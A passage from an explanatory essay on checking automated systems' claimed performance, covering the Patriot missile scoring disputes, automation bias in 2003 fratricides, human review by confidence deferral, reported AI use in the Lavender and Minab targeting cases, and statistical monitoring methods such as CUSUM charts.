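The study's other main source was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. Several times, Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Two batteries may have claimed the same Scud, or a crew may have counted pieces of a broken one separately. The spreadsheet listed some warheads as destroyed when the telephone notes recorded the Scud as diverted, and some entries had no supporting notes. The manager responsible told GAO that he had made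 the spreadsheet to keep his colleagues informed and had never intended it as an analysis of performance. Yet Hildreth estimated that the Army used it to fill gaps in perhaps more than 80 percent of cases.

Nine officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices carried out the assessment with staff from Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for this analysis by April 1992. They knew the system best, but they also had the most to gain from a high score, because the Patriot's reputation helped justify requests for money to improve it. Hildreth suggests that when evidence was missing or contradictory, the scorers tended to favour whichever source pointed to a kill. They could choose only "warhead kill", "mission kill" (a diverted Scud that did no significant damage in the defended area) or "no kill", so an engagement with poor evidence still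 had to count as a success or a failure.

The Army withdrew this study after the criticism. It dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records from individual units, sent a team to Israel and graded the quality of its evidence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, an Army spokesman said the new case went "beyond circumstantial evidence". Army witnesses also told Congress that they had collected data in a war, not on a test range. This is a fair defence of the gaps in the data, but it doesn't justify counting missing data as success.

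### The dispute over television footage

Television crews had filmed many engagements, and two MIT researchers, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, used the tapes as a second source of evidence. Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, reported about 25 clear misses and one hit, which may have been on a piece of fuel tank. He then calculated how unlikely this would be if Patriots had really stopped 80 percent of Scuds in Saudi Arabia. Batteries fired about three interceptors at each Scud. If each has a chance p of hitting, at least one will hit with probability

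1 − (1 − p)³

Setting this to 0.8 gives p = 0.415. The chance of exactly one hit in 26 attempts is 26 × 0.415 × 0.585²⁵, or about 1 in 60,000. If the true rate was 40 percent, the chance is about 1 in 17. The calculation assumes that the filmed engagements were a random sample and that interceptors hit or missed independently. If three interceptors all chase the same piece of debris, they miss together, so the 25 misses are weaker evidence than 25 independent misses would be.

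Lewis and Postol published a fuller analysis in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993) and later extended it, eventually scoring 29 engagements. They counted 28 as failures and left one open because the Scud may have landed outside the defended area. They found no case of a Patriot clearly destroying a warhead.

Critics had already challenged the method at a congressional hearing in April 1992. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, argued that ordinary video was too slow. A camera recording 30 frames per second captures a Scud about once every 70 metres, so an explosion just in front of a warhead would appear behind it in the next frame and look like a miss. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, considered ground damage a better guide. He said a Scud's explosive could demolish most houses, so if an impact did not cause that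 much damage, the warhead had not exploded. This argument is strong when someone has found the impact point, but much of the Saudi evidence did not include an impact point. Both men used charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared.

In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts from universities, industry and the government agreed that the videos could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. They noted that cameras on test ranges record 120 to 250 frames per second, that a single camera can't measure depth, and that broadcasters may have spliced together different engagements. But GAO reported these opinions without doing a technical review of the videos.

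Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the method and rejected most of the objections. Slow video can't show whether a miss was 5 metres or 50, but it can show a very large miss. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap on screen was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Even after allowing for that movement, the explosion would have been about 140 metres or more from the warhead, far beyond the pellets' effective range. Of the 32 attempts they could examine closely, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the explosion covered the Scud on screen, and they did not estimate the distance.

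The panel also pointed out that the two sets of scores could not both be right, because the Army's 59 percent success rate implied 18 failures in all 44 engagements, while Lewis and Postol counted 28 failures in just the 29 engagements they had scored. But the panel had not measured the tapes itself, and one member doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, replied that these scoring rules made success almost impossible. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon. All three authors accepted the eight failures that involved heavy ground damage. But Lewis and Postol had counted 12 others mainly because of flashes on the ground, which they interpreted as exploding warheads. Stein and colleagues argued that a heavy object could cause such a flash just by hitting the ground at high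 speed.

Much of the disagreement depends on these flashes. By the panel's estimates, an intact Scud strikes the ground with more than twice the energy of its explosive, but a warhead that has broken off strikes with only about 7 percent of it. Since the Scuds usually broke up, impact seems less likely to explain most of the flashes. But Stein and colleagues note that even tiny metal cubes produced bright flashes in high-speed tests. The panel also reasoned that nearly all the warheads must have exploded, because the Army had reported only four duds. According to Stein and colleagues, the Army used "dud" only for warheads that searchers recovered intact enough to confirm, so others could have failed to explode without being counted.

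Stein and colleagues also describe two engagements in which the footage showed only clear misses but searchers found debris with Patriot fragment holes or embedded Patriot parts. If those records are right, the footage sometimes failed to show a successful interception. Lewis and Postol also scored three engagements with no recorded ground damage or flash as failures because an object emerged from the explosion on much the same path as before. "Unknown" would have been a better score, since a warhead can stop working without changing course.

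### Why 9 percent is not the success rate

GAO's 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success. It would be the success rate only if every other engagement had failed, which nobody has shown. If we accept the four well-supported kills and the 18 failures in the Army's own count, the other 22 engagements are undecided, and the true rate could be from 9 to 59 percent. If Lewis and Postol's count of 28 failures is correct, the rate can't be above 36 percent. The true rate could also be below 9 percent, because some critics dispute even the best-supported kills.

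The Israeli evidence suggests a low rate. Sullivan and colleagues report that Israel's wartime studies found at most one or two destroyed warheads, and Israeli teams had collected ground evidence quickly after each attack. The Army's figure of 59 percent is therefore hard to defend, but the data still can't establish the true rate, as GAO concluded. Comparing the Army's score for each Scud with the footage might have narrowed the range. The American Physical Society offered to do this in 1994, but the Defense Department declined, saying that another review would add little.

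### Confirmation by other sensors in 2003

Patriots faced Iraqi ballistic missiles again in the 2003 Iraq war. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board declared eight of these engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it called the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

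This is much better evidence than the 1991 log, because the sensors could have contradicted the Patriot's own report. But it doesn't show how much the Patriot had improved, because the 2003 missiles were slower than the modified Scuds and did not break up in flight. The board still thought their short range made them a fairly demanding target. Nine engagements are also very few. A system that stops 75 percent of missiles would stop all nine about 8 percent of the time.

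The success rate also depends on which missiles are counted. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, who objected to the Army's claim of a perfect record. The Army's report listed 23 Iraqi launches and only nine interceptions. The claim and the report can both be correct, because Patriots did not try to stop missiles that threatened nothing they were defending. The count of interceptions also leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriots fired on by mistake.

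### Rules for independent scoring

An organisation should decide how it will establish outcomes before it starts using a system. It needs a second source of evidence that would look different if the system had failed. For the Patriot missile defence system, this could be a warhead recovered from an incoming missile with fragment holes in it, or radar data from another sensor. An explosion in the sky isn't enough, because Patriots exploded whether they hit or missed. Sullivan and colleagues suggest assigning technical staff to collect such evidence separately from the operators, who are too busy during combat. These staff should also record where they searched, so that others can distinguish places where they found no damage from places they didn't search.

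The scoring rules should state what counts as a success, which cases belong in the total and what happens when sources conflict. Writing them down beforehand makes it harder to settle doubtful cases in the system's favour. Testing the rules on cases with known answers also helps. If the Army had applied its rule to Scuds that no Patriot had engaged, it would have found that the rule credited Patriot with some warheads that had failed on their own. Lewis and Postol's rules would have given the wrong result for a warhead that a Patriot had disabled without breaking it up or changing its path.

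Hildreth recommended adding the categories "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown" to the Army's scoring. In its second study, the Army scored two engagements as unknown. Evaluators who use the "unknown" category should report a range instead of a single rate, and the width of the range will show whether they need more evidence.

The people who built, bought or run a system should not be its only scorers. Sullivan and colleagues consider this the first lesson of the Patriot dispute, and Stein and colleagues say they agree almost completely with the panel's lessons. The builders still have to help, because they know what the data mean and can fix faults quickly. They can explain a radar trace to the scorers without deciding its score. Scorers should also score outcomes without seeing the system's assessment, since a log entry of "probable kill" could influence how they read an ambiguous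 photograph.

With these arrangements in place, an evaluator can measure how accurate the log is. Suppose a system records 1,000 successes and scorers investigate a random 100, confirming 60, rejecting 25 and leaving 15 undecided. Between 60 and 75 percent of the sampled successes were therefore real, and sampling error adds about 10 points either way when estimating the share for all 1,000. Leaving out the undecided cases gives 71 percent, which is a fair estimate only if those cases resemble the others. In the Gulf War they probably didn't, because a warhead that exploded in empty desert was less likely to leave evidence that anyone found. The scorers should also check a sample of recorded failures, in case some were successes. The same method can test an AI agent's reports that it has finished its work.

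## Deciding which cases a person must check

Most organisations don't have enough staff to check every output, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to check. The usual rule is to send a person any case below a confidence threshold, which assumes that errors come with low confidence. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because an organisation can instead send a fixed share of cases, starting with the least confident. But if the system gives wrong answers the same confidence as right ones, neither method will direct staff to the errors.

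Suppose a system labels 1,000 satellite images and gets 840 right, and staff have time to check 100. If 60 of the 100 least confident answers are wrong, the other 900 contain 100 errors, so the accuracy of the unchecked answers is 89 percent instead of 84. If 16 of the 100 are wrong, the unchecked answers are no better than before. If only 10 are wrong, accuracy among the unchecked answers falls to 83 percent, and the staff, who see 90 right answers out of 100, may come away with too high an opinion of the system. When the system defers a share d of its cases,

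gain = [d / (1 − d)] × (overall accuracy − accuracy of the deferred cases)

With d at 10 percent, the gain is one ninth of the difference in brackets.

### Errors with high confidence

*Beyond Accuracy* measured this gain for 16 satellite-image models on four collections of images, with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. As the images got worse, the average gain from deferring the least confident 10 percent fell to zero. The gain went slightly below zero for four models, one under cloud and three under sensor noise.

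Part of that fall occurs because lower accuracy limits the possible gain. Average accuracy dropped from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent at the middle level of cloud and 15 percent at the heaviest, where cloud covered the whole image. At 15 percent, even a perfect ranking could gain only 1.7 points (15 divided by 9), because all the deferred answers would be wrong and so would most of the others.

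The study's second measure is less affected by this problem. It averages the error rate over every possible share of deferred cases and subtracts what a perfect ranking would achieve, so zero is ideal. The result rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest. A random ranking scores −a ln a, where a is accuracy, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the three average accuracies. By this rough comparison, confidence lost much of its value as a guide, but a manager who could defer most of the cloudy images would still do better using it than choosing at random. Deferring only 10 percent would leave most of the errors in place if the system is wrong two thirds of the time.

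Deferral is least able to catch confident errors. For 9.9 percent of the test images in the study, the distortion caused a larger change inside the network than it did for most images, and the model then gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would accept all of these errors. They made up about 14 percent of the test images for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6 percent for models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

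All the distortions were synthetic, and the researchers trained only a small final layer on top of each pretrained model, so a fully retrained model might behave differently. They suggest basing deferral on signals other than confidence, such as how far the model's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images, but they did not test this.

### Certifying the answers that nobody checks

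An organisation can test whether the answers above its threshold are accurate enough, instead of trusting the scores. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how many labelled cases this test requires. The evaluator fixes the threshold, takes a fresh random set of labelled cases that the system would accept, and counts the errors. If the limit is a 10 percent error rate, the system passes when a system with a true error rate of 10 percent would make that few errors less than 5 percent of the time. A system that makes no errors therefore needs at least 29 cases to pass, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. With 179 cases, it can make up to 11 errors and still pass.

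A system whose true error rate is 5 percent has about an 80 percent chance of passing with 179 cases. To have the same chance of certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 kinds of request, the evaluator needs 450 accepted cases from each group. If the true error rate is 9 percent, this rises to 13,407 per group, or about 670,000 labels in all. It is therefore almost impossible to certify a system group by group when it is only slightly better than required.

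The researchers also measured coverage, the share of cases that a system could handle alone under a certificate. The table gives averages for one threshold per system.

| System | Accuracy without deferral | Coverage at 80% required accuracy | Coverage at 90% required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment moderation | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin-lesion classification | 86% | 100% | 52% |
| Tool calls by a language model | 83% | 79% | 17% |
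| Recommendations | 76% | 65% | 32% |

The language model was Qwen2.5-14B, which is small and old by current standards, and the test covered single tool calls, not long tasks. Still, the table shows how sharply people's workload can rise with the accuracy requirement. Raising the requirement from 80 to 90 percent increases the share of tool calls that people have to handle from 21 to 83 percent.

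A certificate covers only the kind of cases used in the test. In one experiment, Priye and colleagues tried to repair a certificate for a system that sorts users' requests by intent. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent, the accuracy of accepted answers fell to 75.3 percent, below the required 90 percent. The researchers resampled the old labelled cases to match the new mix and chose a new threshold. Accuracy recovered to 93.5 percent, but coverage was only 45.5 percent, so 545 of every 1,000 requests would go to people.

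That repair used the exact share of out-of-scope requests, which the researchers knew because they had set it. When they estimated the change from unlabelled data, coverage was higher, at 68.7 percent, but accuracy was 86.7 percent, below the requirement. An operator who relies on the estimate could wrongly believe that the certificate is valid again.

For the second change, they left the requests alone and turned a fraction of the confident, correct outcomes into errors. Reweighting can't help because the inputs look the same as before. At a severity of 5 percent, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3 percent at 51.7 percent coverage. At 10 percent, the system could not be certified at any threshold in any run, so people would have to handle every request.

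Certifying each kind of request separately can leave many kinds with no certified answers. In another collection of requests, covering 18 scenarios, two methods each certified answers in fewer than six scenarios on average, leaving more than 12 with none. A single overall certificate would not have shown this, and users in those scenarios would have had no reason to expect worse answers than anyone else.

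### Patriot crews in 2003

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person can judge it independently. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews supervised a largely automatic Patriot system, and US units shot down two friendly aircraft. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three crew members died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry into how crews had come to accept such classifications. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it designs equipment.)

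Earlier tests had indicated that the software misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and training and operating procedures did not reflect the test results. Hawley writes that users "were not informed" of the problems, or that if they were, little effective action followed. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

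The crews had little chance of doing so. Patriot's apparent success in 1991, which the evidence didn't support, had encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the system without question. Training was mostly drills in fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and follow its recommendations without thinking. He warns against placing too much blame on the crews, who had in one sense done what the Army trained them to do.

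They were also using a system whose automatic mode, according to the Defense Science Board, suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days Patriots engaged only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of those aircraft were lost to misclassification, about one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few missiles, those two errors made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US units. With 900 missiles and the same two errors, friendly aircraft would have made up 0.2 percent of engagements.

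The estimate of one in 20,000 is very rough because it is based on only two events. The true rate could plausibly have been from one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. The estimate is also an average over all sorties, including any that never came near a Patriot battery.

Misclassifications that did not lead to a launch were presumably more common. If the software had mislabelled one in every 500 sorties as a missile, it would have reported 82 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so only one in ten reported missiles would have been real. Knowing this would have given crews trained to trust the software a reason to look for more evidence each time it reported a missile.

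More suspicion might still not have been enough, because the crews had little other evidence to consult. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, had performed very poorly. Data links between air defence systems were weak, and a battery could be almost cut off from outside information. The board also cautions that there is often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong.

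Both the board and the Army laboratory recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's account of a later test suggests this is hard to do. The Army tried new software and a new command centre meant to improve the crews' understanding of the air battle, but the test unit was not trained well enough. Friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent.

### A 90 percent sample and a 20-second check

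Organisations sometimes use a sample check to justify reviewing less. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published allegations by Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army checked a random sample of those people, found that Lavender had identified about 90 percent correctly, and then approved wide use of its output. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said its information systems were only tools for analysts.

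If the allegation is true, the checkers could have used the sample to estimate fairly well what share of people were marked correctly. Suppose they examined 300 people and judged 270 correctly marked. The share of correct marks in the whole group from which they drew the sample would then probably be between 87 and 93 percent. That means about 70 to 130 of every 1,000 people marked would be wrongly marked, but the checkers could not tell from the sample which ones.

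It also could not show that the checkers' judgements were right. If they relied on the same phone records or informants as the program, they may have measured agreement with the program more than accuracy. The figure would go out of date if the army later accepted people with lower scores. For example, if 95 percent of the first 10,000 people were marked correctly but only 80 percent of the next 20,000, the overall figure would be 85 percent, and a sample from the first group would have missed the decline.

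A 20-second check of a person's sex would leave most of the errors in place. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women but leaves 80 wrongly marked men, so the share of correct marks rises only from 90 to 92 percent. The records would still show that a person had reviewed all 1,000, which would take one reviewer less than six hours.

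Statistics alone can't determine whether an error rate of one in ten is acceptable. A shop could accept it for product recommendations. For decisions to kill people, a sample in which 90 percent of identifications were correct is a strong argument for reviewing each case more carefully. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked as targets would be misidentified. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure the danger to anyone near the target.

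### Maven and the school in Minab

The Pentagon's Maven software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. Air Force Times relays accuracy figures from 2024 of about 60 percent overall and under 30 percent in bad conditions, but doesn't give the number of images, the kinds of object or the scoring method. The figures could be the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. They also predate the Iran war of 2026, by which time Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude. They are a reason to ask for results under specific conditions, but poor evidence of how accurate Maven is today.

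On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, although members of Congress said the officer in charge submitted a first version in April, according to KEYT. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

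Their accounts agree that the intelligence was old. Sources told CNN that the US military's Central Command had set the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not record the school. The building had once been inside a military compound, and Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst noted the changes in 2019. But the analyst's tool was not linked to the official target database, and although others reviewed the site several times, nobody updated its database entry.

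According to these accounts, the error came from outdated data, not a mistaken confidence score. Even if a perfectly calibrated image classifier had been right about every old photograph of the compound, the target would still have been a school. Sending low-confidence cases to a person would not have helped either, unless the age of the data had lowered the target's confidence score.

Maven's part in the strike is less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes its title from its sources' conclusion. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, and describes AI's role as unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general, was stating his own belief that a human made the final call, not a finding of the investigation.

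Bloomberg also published an investigation in September, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes further than the text, which lists reliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. If this account is right, those personnel were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. Patriot's developers made the reverse mistake by relying on crews to catch the software's errors.

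Another account suggests that there was a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to reverify the old intelligence. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The two accounts are compatible if the platform flagged the age of the data and Maven failed to flag that newer images contradicted it. If CNN's sources are right, this was not a silent failure, and better detection alone would not have prevented it.

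The pace of the campaign left little time for checking. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Erfan writes that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. One person working for 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, and ten people would have had 14 minutes. Staff had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war, which would have allowed more time for checking, but only if somebody used it.

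More time would not have helped reviewers who had only the old file, either. Semafor points out that unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder describes an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence. Such a tool could be valuable if it compares each target with recent images and public records; the school, for example, had its own website. Before relying on it, the military should run it on old target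 files known to be wrong and count how many it flags. Otherwise staff may again assume that intelligence is being checked when it isn't.

### Where to spend reviewers' time

Because deferral sends people only low-confidence cases, they should also check some high-confidence cases chosen at random. Suppose a system's answers above the threshold should be 95 percent right, and staff check 50 of them each week and investigate if they find seven or more errors. They will investigate in about 1 percent of weeks if accuracy is still 95 percent, and in about 98 percent of weeks if it has fallen to 75 percent. If accuracy has fallen only to 90 percent, they will investigate in just 23 percent of weeks, so an organisation that cares about falls of this size needs a larger sample.

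Reviewers should give their own answer before seeing the system's, and should not know which cases came from the random sample. Managers can also mix in a few cases with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 percent, review will only reduce a system's error rate from 10 percent to 7 percent, assuming the reviewers introduce no errors of their own.

When decisions take seconds, as with Patriot, staff can do the random checks afterwards. The military knows where its own aircraft flew, so it can compare their routes with the software's recorded classifications and count how often the software misclassified an aircraft as a missile. This would reveal errors that did not lead to a launch, which are more common than fatal ones and give a much earlier warning.

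The time available for review has to limit how many cases the organisation accepts. A manager should measure how long a proper check takes, including getting evidence from outside the system. If it takes 15 minutes, ten reviewers working eight hours can check 320 cases a day. If the system sends them 1,000, each case will get less than five minutes. The manager can then hire more reviewers, let cases wait or use the system for less, but shouldn't record these shorter reviews as proper checks.

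Displays should show how accurate the system has been under current conditions, next to its confidence in the case at hand. Suppose Maven is right 60 percent of the time overall but only 30 percent of the time in bad weather, and a fifth of its images come from bad weather. It must then be right 67.5 percent of the time in other weather, so a display that always showed 60 percent would be misleading in any weather. A better display would show 30 percent in bad weather and 67.5 percent otherwise, along with the number of labelled cases behind each figure. For a Patriot crew, it would also show how many friendly aircraft were flying for each enemy missile.

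If there are no labelled cases for the current conditions, the display should show that, and the system should pass the case to a person however high its confidence is. The same rule can cover an unfamiliar sensor angle, heavy cloud or a target file that nobody has checked against recent images. Unlike a confidence threshold, this rule doesn't depend on the system's estimate of whether it is right.

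## Monitoring with outcome data

Labelled cases from current conditions show whether a system still performs as it should, and a very large fall shows up after only a few of them. Suppose a program states 90 percent confidence, as the Air Force's did, and a unit checks five of its detections at random. The unit raises an alarm if two or fewer are right. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of an alarm is

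P(alarm) = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³

with one term each for zero, one and two right answers. If the program really is right 90 percent of the time, this comes to 0.00001 + 0.00045 + 0.0081, so there is a false alarm less than 1 percent of the time. If it is right 25 percent of the time, the sum is 0.237 + 0.396 + 0.264, and the check catches the failure about 90 percent of the time.

Smaller falls take many more cases. The usual approximation for the number needed is

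n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

p₀ is the claimed accuracy and p₁ is the lower accuracy that the evaluator wants to catch. Setting z_α to 1.645 allows false alarms 5 percent of the time, and setting z_β to 1.282 gives a 90 percent chance of catching the fall (the test's power). For a fall from 90 percent to 80 percent, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4, or 1.006. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 101 cases. The exact figures differ slightly because errors come in whole numbers. With 100 cases and an alarm at 16 or more errors, false alarms occur 4 percent of the time and the test catches the fall 87 percent of the time.

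Distinguishing 90 percent from 85 percent takes about 360 cases, and distinguishing it from 88 percent takes about 2,070. These figures treat the 90 percent as a fixed claim. If the 90 percent is an estimate from an earlier sample, it has its own error, and distinguishing it from 80 percent takes about 215 cases from each period.

With enough cases, a test will also detect drops in performance too small to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a tolerable drop in advance and testing whether performance has fallen by more than that. It cites a review that found only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

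### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent applies to one test. If a hospital tests new data every month and the system does not get worse, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Even the five-case check, with its rate under 1 percent, would give at least one false alarm in 36 percent of years if the unit repeated it weekly. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset raises the rate more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the one before, but the rate still rises well above 5 percent.

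The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent among the twelve monthly tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 percent, but it needs about 170 cases instead of 101 to keep the same power. Each test also uses only one month's cases, so accuracy could fall to 85 percent and stay there while each month's result looked like ordinary bad luck.

### A cumulative-sum chart, case by case

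A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from one case to the next. Suppose the evaluator wants to catch a fall from 90 to 80 percent accuracy. A wrong answer is twice as likely at 80 percent as at 90 (0.2 against 0.1), while a right answer is slightly less likely (0.8 against 0.9). The logarithms of these two ratios are 0.693 and −0.118, which are close to a ratio of 6 to −1. So the evaluator can follow these steps:

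1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add 6 for each wrong answer and subtract 1 for each right one.
3. If the score would go below 0, set it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a control limit, such as 20.

Here is a run of 21 cases.

| Cases | Answers | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 right | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 6 |
| 4–10 | 7 right | 0 |
| 11 | Wrong | 6 |
| 12–13 | 2 right | 4 |
| 14 | Wrong | 10 |
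| 15 | Right | 9 |
| 16 | Wrong | 15 |
| 17–18 | 2 right | 13 |
| 19 | Wrong | 19 |
| 20 | Right | 18 |
| 21 | Wrong | 24: alarm |

The error in case 3 had no lasting effect because seven right answers followed it. The later errors came close together, so the score climbed. It was last at 0 after case 10, which gives a rough estimate of when the trouble began.

Resetting the score to 0 keeps earlier good performance from hiding a later decline. Without the reset, a system that had answered 500 cases at 90 percent accuracy would have a score of about −150, and later errors would have to offset that before an alarm could sound.

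A higher control limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With a limit of 20, a system that stays at 90 percent accuracy sets off a false alarm about every 250 cases, and a fall to 80 percent is detected after about 37 cases. With a limit of 30, false alarms come about every 920 cases, but the same fall takes about 61 cases to detect. If accuracy fell to 25 percent, even the limit of 30 would be reached in about eight cases. These figures are averages, and a single run can be much shorter or longer.

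### Sequential tests and false-alarm budgets

A sequential probability ratio test uses the same points to decide once whether a system's accuracy is nearer 90 or 80 percent. The score can go below 0, and the evaluator stops when it reaches either of two limits. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power, the evaluator concludes that accuracy is 80 percent if the score reaches about 25, or 90 percent if it reaches about −19. In the run above, the score without resets would be 21 after 21 cases, so the evaluator would keep checking. The test takes 50 to 60 cases on average, about half the fixed sample of 101. It suits a decision about whether to accept a system, while a CUSUM chart suits a system that may fail at an unknown later date.

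Hospitals need to chart predicted probabilities as well as right and wrong answers, and their patients change over time. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a CUSUM chart for these conditions. It is designed to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period to a set level, such as 10 percent. The method first estimates normal performance from an initial group of patients. As each new patient arrives, a computer simulates the outcome many times as if nothing had changed and draws a chart for each simulated series. It then sets the alarm limit so that the share of simulated charts crossing it for the first time matches the part of the allowed false-alarm chance assigned to that moment. In their tests, the method gave too many false alarms when the initial group was small.

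A test of the chart used past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco and a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The model was trained on data up to May 2019, and 200 patients were used to set up the chart. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a false-alarm limit of 20 percent. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and gave an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, so the chart could show roughly when the problem began but not what caused it.

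A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients, did not set off an alarm. This is weak evidence that retraining prevented the problem, because monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, after an initial period that already included pandemic patients. In simulations, retraining sometimes restored calibration before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger an alarm on the chart, particularly when the shift was small.

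### Four clinical systems after deployment

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during this time. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope, which falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

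| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, System A's AUROC changed by no more than chance could explain, but its slope clearly dropped. With a slope of 0.71, if System A gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the actual odds differed only about fivefold. System D is an exception. Its AUROC fell the most of any system's and its slope fell the least, so a hospital that monitored only the slope would have underestimated the system's decline.

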